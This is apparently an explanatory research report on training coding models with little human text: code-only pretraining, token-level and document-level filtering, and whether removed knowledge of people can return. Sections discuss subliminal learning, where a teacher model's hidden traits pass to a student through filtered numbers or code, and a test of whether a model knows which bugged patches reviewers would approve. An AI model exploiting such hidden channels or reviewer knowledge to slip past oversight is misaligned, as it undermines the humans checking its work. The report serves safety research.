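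The new scores wouldn't be comparable with published ones, because a test gives away function names and expected results. The evaluator should therefore test an ordinary model and a stripped one in both ways. With invented scores, the outcome might be:

| | Task stated as an issue | Task stated as failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60% | 66% |
| Stripped model | 15% | 58% |

Here the stripped model is 45 points behind when given issues and only 8 behind when given tests. Roughly 8 points of the gap would come from weaker repair skill, and the other 37 from not understanding the issues.

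Test results can help even a model that reads well. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a task description and a faulty program written by one of their two language models, it repaired 17% to 20% of the programs. When they also gave it the output of the failing tests, it repaired 45% to 50%.

A set of input-output pairs contains even less language than a test, but it may not define the task. In the medicine app, a pair could consist of a day on which the reminder came at eight and the time of the next reminder. On most days, Dev's old line and his new ones give the same answer, because eight o'clock is 24 hours after eight o'clock. Only the two clock changes a year tell them apart. If the evaluator picks ten days at random, the chance of including at least one change is

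1 − (363/365)¹⁰ ≈ 5%

In Absolute Zero, each induction task includes a short written message about the program, because any number of programs can fit the same input-output pairs. A model without language would need carefully chosen pairs instead.

A formal specification covers every case at once. For any patient *p* and time *t*, with all times in the patient's home time zone, the specification could be

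date(next(*p*, *t*)) = date(*t*) + 1 day

clock(next(*p*, *t*)) = breakfast(*p*)

A program could check this on thousands of random dates, or try to prove it for all of them, and a repair that works only on 31 March would fail the check. But the specification can still be wrong. It would require a reminder at two in the morning if Marta's father went on holiday from Berlin to New York. Kumar and Garrabrant expected explicit specifications to leave out things that people care about, and here the model would have no way to detect the omission.

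Tests and specifications also leave out much of a programmer's work. Wei and colleagues say that unit tests cover only part of software engineering and can't alone validate projects that take months and involve thousands of connected decisions. A model that works only from tests doesn't have to ask a user what an unclear request means, explain a change to a colleague, or decide which of two complaints is more urgent. Self-Play SWE-RL also treats the original code as correct, so the solver never has to question the task.

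Somebody must also write the test. The medicine app may well have passed all its tests when Marta sent her third report, because nobody had thought of the clock change. A person or a second model would have to understand her complaint and turn it into a test before a model that can't read could fix the bug. The second model would need the knowledge of people that the developer had kept out of the first.

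## Code-only training: how much coding skill depends on ordinary text

Most comparisons so far probably understate how much coding skill is lost by removing human text, because they started from models already trained on a large part of the web. Song and colleagues, for example, trained on comment-free code but started from Llama 2. A developer who wants a model with little knowledge of people can't start from such a model.

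Better evidence comes from models trained from scratch on little except code. Several exist, but most are small or old, and all of their training sets still contain a good deal of English.

### Starting from a text model or from nothing

In 2021, OpenAI built Codex, the model family behind GitHub Copilot, usually by training GPT-3, a general language model, on another 100 billion tokens, using 159 GB of Python from GitHub. It also trained models on code from scratch. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) write that they expected GPT-3's command of English to help, because users would describe their tasks in English. To their surprise, models that started from GPT-3 ended up no better than models trained from scratch. They did learn faster, so the team kept starting from GPT-3. The team suspects that the Python corpus was large enough to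 make up for the missing text. They report no scores for this comparison, so it is hard to judge how close the two kinds of model were.

In 2021, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists smaller fine-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that solve 83% to 88%.

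Two years later, Meta found that starting from a text model worked better. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) took Llama 2, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 500 billion, 85% of them code. They also trained an identical 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same mix. Its final loss only matched what Code Llama had reached about halfway through that mix, with 240 billion fewer tokens, and the gap was still growing.

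Ordinary text doesn't explain all of this lead, because Llama 2 had already trained on 80 billion tokens of code before the experiment. At 85% code, 240 billion tokens contain about 204 billion tokens of code. If a token of code is equally useful whenever a model trains on it, the earlier 80 billion explain about two fifths of the lead. The fresh model also wasn't trained only on code. Its mix included 8% text about code and 7% ordinary text, 75 billion tokens in total.

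The *Stable Code Technical Report* (2024) describes a fairer comparison, which counts all the code each model was ever trained on. The text model, Stable LM 3B, had been trained on 100 billion tokens of code and 3.9 trillion tokens of other material. When the total amount of code was equal, models that continued from Stable LM stayed ahead of models trained from scratch at every point. This is fairly good evidence that training on a lot of text first helps a model to program.

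Training on ordinary text is an inefficient way to teach a model programming. Llama 2 was trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of material other than code, and this saved at most 240 billion tokens of later training. Starting from a text model makes sense if one already exists, or if users also want to talk to the model about other things. A developer who leaves out the text could probably reach the same loss by training longer on code, as long as there is enough code.

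### Adding text to the mix

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters from scratch, each on 200 billion tokens. Code made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data, and text made up the rest. The average score on HumanEval and MBPP rose linearly with the share of code. The code-only model scored 2.6 times as high as the one trained on 25% code, and the model trained without code solved none of the problems.

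In this design, every token of text takes the place of a token of code, so the code-only model was trained on four times as much code as the model it beat by a factor of 2.6. The result is useful to a company with a fixed training budget, but it doesn't show whether text itself helps or harms coding skill.

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) come closer to an answer because they compare models trained on equal amounts of code. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of code. Then they repeated the series with two mixtures of code and text, one with 30% text and the other with 70%. They measured the loss on a company's private code, which was not in any model's training data, and fitted a formula to the results.

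According to the formula, text helps a very small model that has little code to learn from. At 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gives the lowest loss however much code the model reads, and adding text without removing any code makes the model slightly worse at predicting code. The benefit for small models is less certain because it is clearest at 31.6 million parameters, which is an extrapolation from an experiment whose smallest model had 200 million.

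These results seem to contradict Code Llama and Stable Code, where text helped models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The order of training may explain the difference. Llama 2 was trained mostly on text first and mostly on code afterwards, so it could adapt to code at the end, whereas Luo and colleagues' models were trained on both until the last step. The amount of text may also matter. Even the largest mixture in their experiment contained at most about 300 billion tokens of text, less than a tenth of what Stable LM was trained on. Text may mainly interfere with learning code at a few hundred billion tokens but improve coding at several trillion.

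Luo and colleagues also found that code-only models need an unusual amount of data for their size. They spent the same amount of computation in three ways:

| Parameters | Tokens of code | Tokens per parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

A well-known rule for ordinary text is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For code, 150 worked better, probably because code is so repetitive that a model needs a lot of it to learn anything new. At that ratio, the 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3 are enough for a model with about 33 billion parameters. The true figure is probably lower, since the best ratio rises with the amount of computation. This isn't a hard limit, because the losses in the table differ by less than 2% and a developer can train on the same code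 more than once. But a developer who wants a very large model without ordinary text could well run short of code.

### A misleading winner in the Qwen2.5-Coder report

The Chinese company Alibaba ran a similar test to choose the training mix for its Qwen2.5-Coder models. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, compared three blends for the 7-billion-parameter version. These are some of the scores:

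| Code : text : maths | Common coding benchmarks | BigCodeBench | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 : 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 |
| 85 : 10 : 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| 70 : 20 : 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 |

Hui and colleagues conclude that the training mix with 70% code performed best, and they suggest that text and maths may help with coding once the mix contains enough of them. In their results, however, the 70% mix leads only on the average over all subjects. On both coding measures, training on code alone scored highest, by 1.5 and 2 points.

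That lead is too small to mean much. The blend with 85% code scored below both of the others on coding, which is odd if the share of code has a steady effect. Either a small share of text harms coding more than a larger share does, or scores vary by several points between runs by chance.

The test models had probably already been trained on general text before the experiment. The pure-code model scored 42.8% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing gives about 25%. The released Qwen2.5-Coder models were built by further training Qwen2.5, a general language model, and the test models most likely were too. If so, the experiment measured the effect of removing web text from later training, which is the weaker kind of comparison.

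Alibaba trained the final models on 5.2 trillion tokens of the 70:20:10 blend. Recent code models still use similar mixes. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a mix with 78% source code and 10% maths. Users want a coding assistant that can also do maths and hold a conversation, so a company has good reasons to include text even if it doesn't improve the coding score.

### Completing code and answering a request

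A model can be good at continuing a program but bad at writing one from a description. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) showed this difference in an early comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*. They trained PolyCoder, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, only on code in 12 programming languages. Training took about six weeks on one machine with eight GPUs and stopped before the model had processed the whole corpus.

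They compared it with Codex and four other open models, including CodeParrot and GPT-Neo. CodeParrot had read only Python. GPT-Neo had read the Pile, a large collection of books, web pages, forum posts and other text with some code in it. One of the measures was perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones, so lower is better.

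| | PolyCoder | CodeParrot | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Tokens read | 39 billion | 26 billion | 420 billion |
| Python tokens read | 2.5 billion | 26 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Perplexity on C | 2.33 | 19.23 | 3.69 |
| Perplexity on Python | 3.18 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 5.59% | 3.58% | 6.41% |

PolyCoder predicted C better than every other model in the study, including Codex, which had a perplexity of 2.55. C was also the largest part of PolyCoder's training corpus. To complete code, a model apparently needs enough code in the right language and very little else.

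CodeParrot was trained on six times as much Python as GPT-Neo and predicted Python slightly better, but it solved fewer HumanEval problems. GPT-Neo may have interpreted the task descriptions better because it was trained on so much text. Xu and colleagues think that technical text, such as questions and answers from programming forums, may have been particularly useful. But the gap is only about five problems out of 164, and GPT-Neo is almost twice as large as CodeParrot. A smaller GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved about two more problems than CodeParrot.

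All these models are so weak by current standards that the differences may not hold for better ones. OpenCoder is a much stronger test. Huang and colleagues trained this 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2.5 trillion tokens. About 92% of its main corpus was source files and notebooks, and most of the rest was web pages about code. Before fine-tuning, it solved 64.6% of HumanEval, compared with 61.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. By Huang and colleagues' count, the Qwen model was trained on more than nine times as many tokens, many of them ordinary text.

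After fine-tuning, the order changed, with OpenCoder scoring 83% and the Qwen model 88%. The two companies used different fine-tuning data, so the missing text may not explain the change. OpenCoder's own fine-tuning added a lot of human language. The first stage alone had about 4 million examples, including 700,000 from conversations between real users and chatbots. Language models had also written some of the exercises and textbook passages used in the last part of pretraining.

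OpenCoder still makes a good case that a model doesn't need general web text in pretraining to write short programs on request. The case is narrower than it sounds, because HumanEval's requests are written as docstrings. One problem is to sum the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and its docstring includes a few examples with the right answers. A model that learned its English from docstrings gets the task in the form it knows best. Marta's complaint about her father's heart tablets would be a much harder test.

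Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, offer some evidence on that kind of reading. They trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch, five times for each mixture of code and text. In one series, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens and code replaced up to 90% of the text. In the other, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of text and added code, up to half of the total data. Any harm in the second series therefore can't come from training on less text.

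Petty and colleagues left out coding tasks, but two of their other tests resemble parts of a programmer's job:

- **Turning a sentence into a formula.** After some fine-tuning, the model had to translate sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical notation. The hard cases put a familiar phrase in a part of the sentence where the model had never seen it. In the simpler of two notations, the trend line for these cases rises by about 15 points from no code to only code.
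- **Understanding a hint.** Somebody asks "But aren't you afraid?" and hears that sharks never attack anybody. The model has to decide whether that means yes or no. Accuracy fell as the share of code rose, in both series.

Reading code therefore seems to help a model follow exact instructions but harm its ability to follow indirect ones. Users who report bugs are often indirect. For example, a user who writes that this is her third report means that the earlier fixes didn't work or that nobody tried to fix the bug. These results come from very small models, and a larger one might learn to understand hints from far less text.

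Petty and colleagues also warn that a model trained on hardly any text may be of little use even for programming, because it can't understand what people ask for. Aryabumi and colleagues' results suggest that a moderate amount of text is enough to prevent the worst of this. Their models' scores on reasoning in ordinary language held up until code made up three quarters of the data. With code alone, the score was 18.3% lower than with text alone.

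### The English in a code-only corpus

All of these models were trained on some human text. In a table of design choices, Xu and colleagues describe PolyCoder's knowledge of natural language as "Learned from comments in the code".

Comments make up roughly a sixth of source files. If that holds for OpenCoder's corpus, the model's pretraining included about 380 billion tokens of comments, close to the roughly 388 billion non-code tokens used to train GPT-Neo. By this crude measure, a "code-only" model from 2024 was trained on about as much human writing as a general language model from 2021. The estimate is probably too high, because OpenCoder was trained on its corpus more than once, some comments are disabled code, and Huang and colleagues had removed repetitive copyright notices from more than 15% of the files. But even a quarter of the estimate would be more than twice the amount of code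 used to train PolyCoder.

The "code-only" label also covers quite different corpora. For PolyCoder, Xu and colleagues took only files in each project's main programming language, which excludes almost all README files. In another of their experiments, Aryabumi and colleagues used a "code" model whose training data was one-fifth markup, a category that includes Markdown and therefore READMEs. Hui and colleagues count pull requests and commits as source code, so their pure-code blend may have contained plenty of the discussion that code-only training is supposed to leave out.

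None of the code-only language models above was trained on code with the comments removed. The closest is Lachaux and colleagues' TransCoder, but its task doesn't involve processing requests. Petty and colleagues leave removing comments to future work, but suspect it would matter because a comment next to code links the code to a description of its meaning in words.

Their suspicion seems right for some skills and doubtful for others. A model trained without comments should complete code about as well as PolyCoder, since most of what it needs for that is in the code. It would probably do very badly on HumanEval, at least until it was fine-tuned to connect English with programs. Measuring how much fine-tuning that takes would show how little human language a coding model can get by with. The experiment needn't be large, since one of Aryabumi and colleagues' small models took 4,736 chip-hours,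 or less than a day on 256 chips.

### Replacing text with checked exercises

Aryabumi and colleagues also changed the contents of a code-only corpus while keeping its size the same. These are the changes in score relative to a model trained on ordinary source files alone:

| Part of the code replaced | Replaced with | Coding benchmarks | Reasoning in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Markup | −15.7% | +2.8% |
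| 15% | Issues, forum threads and notebooks | −9.4% | +6.3% |
| 10% | Verified Python exercises | +44.9% | +9% |

The middle row is rare evidence of how human discussion affects a model trained on no general text. Adding it made the model better with language and worse at coding. Aryabumi and colleagues think the coding score fell simply because the benchmarks test Python and the new material contained less of it. It is also unclear how much of the material was issues, since they list commits as a data source instead. Still, the result fits the evidence from pull requests, where issue text seemed mainly to help models learn to read requests.

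The exercises produce by far the largest gain in the table. They are machine-generated Python problems that the team describes as formally verified. The set has only 3.2 billion tokens, so at 10% of the training data, the model must have trained on each exercise about six times. Part of the gain probably comes from the exercises' resemblance to the benchmarks, which are also short Python problems. The exercises are proprietary, and it is unclear how much English they contain. If a language model wrote them, they carry over some of what it had learned from people.

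For Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose, the ideal replacement would be data that no person or language model has written, such as strings that a simple program generates from the rules of an artificial language. Petty and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on such languages made models better at combining familiar parts in new ways. This ability is useful for programming, but the studies are about generalisation and provide little evidence about whether a model can write working code. It would be sensible to train on such data before real code, so that the model needs less of the code to learn about structure, but this first stage would not teach the model what the words in a request mean.

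### Working through a real project

None of the comparisons between code-only and mixed training used SWE-bench or anything like it. Their benchmarks test models on writing short functions, and the older ones were made when models could do little more. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a lack of ordinary text would probably hurt performance most on real projects.

A programmer fixing a bug in a large project reads a report, guesses which part of the program it concerns, consults the documentation, makes a plan and revises it when an error message appears. Most of this, apart from the edit itself, involves ordinary language. The strong agents from earlier sections also reason in prose before they act, and they all began as models with ordinary pretraining. A code-only model might know the programming language perfectly and still have no good way to plan.

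The error messages, docstrings and comments in source files contain more ordinary language than one might expect. OpenCoder was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of such material, so it may well have learned enough to follow a technical bug report, though perhaps not one written by a worried daughter.

OpenCoder would also be a good model to test this on. Researchers could midtrain it and a general model of the same size on the pull requests from Clean-PR, fine-tune both identically, and compare them on SWE-bench with tasks stated as issues and as failing tests. Midtraining each model should take about a quarter of the computation that Zhu and colleagues needed for their model, which is four times as large. OpenCoder can read only 8,192 tokens at a time, which is probably too few for the average Clean-PR example, so they would first have to train it to handle longer inputs.

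## Filtering a subject out of pretraining: what knowledge is left

The experiments so far measured only how well a model codes after training without some kind of human content. Kumar and Garrabrant care about how much the model still knows about people, and no published experiment seems to have removed that knowledge from code data and then tested the model for it. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who filtered two other subjects, biological threats and medicine, out of ordinary web text.

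### How to test for knowledge of people

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and researchers have built many benchmarks for it. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a paper on training models to be more aware of their users, combines these with benchmarks that test whether a model uses the information it has about a user in its answers. Both kinds are necessary because a model can correctly infer someone's state of mind and still fail to act on it.

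A model can score well on a test without having the ability being tested. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of Anne, who is looking for her fork. A model may correctly predict that she will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. A model trained on filtered data could also score poorly on a benchmark such as SWE-bench only because it did not understand the question.

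Tests written as code would partly avoid the second problem. An evaluator could give the model the line `if hour < 12: return "Good ` and check how much probability it assigns to "morning". A test closer to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry would use patches with planted bugs, including some patches that human reviewers had approved. The evaluator would train a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations which patches the reviewers had approved. If the classifier did worse with the stripped model's activations than with an ordinary model's, the stripped model would probably know less about reviewers.

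### Deep Ignorance: dropping whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to make models that people can safely download. Anyone with a copy of a model can retrain it, and a little retraining usually undoes a habit of refusing dangerous questions. The team therefore tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of the model from the start. Their filter has two stages:

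1. A keyword search flags every document with two or more terms from a list. A language model drew up the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass without further checks.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which of them to drop.

The classifier stage used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs. For the main pretraining run, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of all documents. They used the classifier only for one version of the data in the final 50 billion tokens of training.

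They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models needed slightly more than one pass over their smaller corpus to reach the same total.

On the usual multiple-choice test, a model can get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a version that hides the choices and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, though none of the tests involved programming.

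O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge in three ways:

- **Training on the removed subject.** The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. That is more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist.
- **Training on unrelated text.** Further training on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining.
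- **Text in the prompt.** When the prompt included a summary of a biology paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. They lacked the facts but could still use them.

### Labelling single tokens

Dropping a document also removes everything harmless in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed only the words related to the subject they were filtering out. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep neighbouring subjects such as biology.

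No collection of texts has a label on each medical word, so they made the labels themselves using a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content.

1. A language model described each feature, and another picked out those related to medicine. About 600 remained after a quality check.
2. Rathi and Radford marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly.
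3. They extended the mark to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".
4. They trained a small classifier to imitate these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Its F1 score was 89%, measured against imperfect labels.

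Rathi and Radford then compared loss masking with removal, which also keeps each medical token out of the model's input by replacing it with a placeholder.

For a given loss of medical skill, token filtering did less damage to biology than dropping whole documents, because many documents mixed medical and non-medical text. Only about 23% of the documents in the corpus had no medical tokens. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of all documents, and half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical.

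They expressed the effect as a slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount *C*₀. Then

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀

The slowdown grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, it was about 30-fold for dropping documents and more than 7,000-fold for removing tokens. The largest token-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the one trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Scores outside medicine and biology did not noticeably change.

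Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so filtering code only during midtraining would probably achieve little. Removal was also harder to reverse than masking, since an attacker needed about four times as much medical text to bring the model's medical skill back to normal. This fits the earlier evidence that a model learns from masked text.

### Why the method suits code files

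In the medicine app, the comment about Jonas and the older users is directly above the function that calculates the next reminder. A document filter has to keep or remove both, but a token filter can remove just the comment.

The difference is large when human content is thin but widespread. If a share *r* of all lines gives something away about people, and such lines are scattered at random, the share of files with at least one of them is

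1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

where *n* is the number of lines per file. For files of 200 lines, one such line in a thousand is enough to put 18% of the files on a document filter's list. One line in a hundred puts 87% on it, while a perfect token filter would remove just 1% of the lines. Real comments cluster in certain files, so the true loss would be somewhat smaller.

The labels don't need to be as fine-grained as those for medicine. When Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, it still learned to pick out individual tokens, and the filtering was only slightly less effective. For code, a language model could label whole comments in a sample of files, and a small classifier could learn from these labels. Running that classifier over the corpus would take far less computation than rewriting the comments.

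Rathi and Radford used the same placeholder for every removed token. Doing this to names in the time-keeping function would turn `employee` and `manager` into the same word, so a filter for code should give each name its own placeholder, as Chirkova and Troshin did. Even that filter wouldn't remove the programmer's style.

### Text that other models wrote

Language models write a growing share of the code on GitHub. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI generated more than 30% of new Python functions by US users at the end of 2024. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests in open AI research projects by mid-2026. This is a minimum, because many programmers who use AI leave no trace of it. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that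 comments mentioning AI use rose substantially between December 2022 and March 2026.

Much of this text has ordinary human content, such as a comment explaining what users expect, and a token filter can treat it like any other comment. A more worrying possibility is that model-written code passes something on even after a filter has removed everything visible.

Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered it, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers then prefers owls too. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning.

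The filter in such experiments can be very strict. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dropped every answer that contained anything other than three-digit numbers and separators. In one of their setups, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves still rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

According to Blank and colleagues, the effect appears mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. In their explanation, the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This shift leaves slight traces in the numbers, and a student trained on them learns a similar shift. A different model represents owls differently, so it doesn't learn the shift from the same traces.

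Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary, though it makes a great difference. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median increase in these runs |
|---|---|---|
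| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The results come from small models and mostly concern favourite animals. Findings also conflict on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small add-on to the student, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all of the student's weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights.

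A model trained from scratch on GitHub code should be fairly safe from this. It shares no starting point with the commercial models that wrote the code. Those models also had many different instructions, so no single trait should dominate. Tang and colleagues also found that student models taken from early in pretraining picked up little.

The risk is greater if a company uses one of its own models to rewrite comments or generate exercises, then fine-tunes a closely related model on the result. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly when each later model trains on the previous one's output. A company can reduce the risk by using an unrelated model for the rewriting.

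It is also doubtful whether knowledge of people could pass this way. A student that comes to prefer owls already knew what an owl was. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such experiments cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of an owl. Nobody seems to have tested whether a student that knows little about people can learn about them from filtered code.

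Removing all model-written code would be difficult. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran detectors on several projects, and the detectors flagged 82% of one project's 2021 code as probably model-written. Hardly anyone programmed with a language model in 2021, so most of these must be false alarms. Using only code from before a cutoff date is more reliable. The first version of The Stack, from 2022, is older than most model-written code, but it is far smaller than version 3 and has no recent libraries.

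### People are a harder subject than medicine

Biology and medicine are bounded subjects. Rathi and Radford defined medicine largely by the topics in medical exams, and O'Brien and colleagues could list the relevant biology terms. Knowledge of people has no comparable syllabus, and a keyword list would be of little use because "user" appears in a large share of all programs. Even human reviewers would disagree about whether to remove `breakfast_time`.

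This makes classifier errors more frequent and more harmful. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a few extra errors made an accurate filter much less effective. Because human content is in nearly every file, missing even a small share of it leaves a lot of text. Suppose 5% of the roughly 800 billion comment tokens in The Stack v3 reveal something about people. A classifier that finds 90% of these would leave 4 billion tokens, about 13 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attempt to restore the removed biology. Even StarPII's recall of 97.4%, achieved on the much easier task of finding names, would leave about 1 billion.

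A model can learn something of a subject from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, though trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in a few of them. They also warn that very large models might learn a removed subject from the few examples a filter misses, which would reverse the favourable trend with scale.

A model that has learned about people from fragments may be worse than one that was never filtered. Kumar and Garrabrant want a system to model people either very well or not at all. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were somewhere in between, and their fluent answers were often wrong.

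Because human and social content is spread thinly through code, a filter that works on tokens would remove relatively little data. Deleting every comment would remove about a sixth of the corpus. Rathi and Radford tested filters that removed up to half of all tokens. They found that strict filters gave larger models a better balance between lost medical skill and retained general skill, but also lowered overall performance. A developer could therefore set a strict threshold for comments, since a false alarm there removes only a technical remark, while a false alarm on a name or string damages the program itself.

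The damage to related skills could be more serious. Filtering out medical tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. Removing content about people could similarly weaken a model's understanding of what a user wants, which is probably the most closely related skill and is the one a coding assistant needs most.

The comparison looks worst for code when it comes to relearning what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to find good text on biological threats, since the dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about people is free and almost unavoidable. Training on Wikipedia didn't restore knowledge of biological threats, but it would teach a model about people, as would fine-tuning on conversations with real users, which OpenCoder received.

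The prompt would also supply human content every time someone used the model. Marta writes in her issue that her father is 81 and takes heart tablets, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a filtered model could use such facts immediately. It might still be unable to infer what she doesn't state, such as how much patience she has left.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the corpus, and much less well for general tendencies. They base this partly on earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. Knowledge of people includes some precise facts, such as when lateness is excused at a particular office. But much of it is a general sense of how people react, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

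Developers could measure how long a stripped model stays ignorant about people by training it on increasing amounts of conversation and testing after each stage how well it understands requests and predicts reviewers' behavior. If it learned to understand requests long before it could predict reviewers, they could stop training in between. If it learned both at about the same time, filtering the corpus would mainly delay what the model learns about people.
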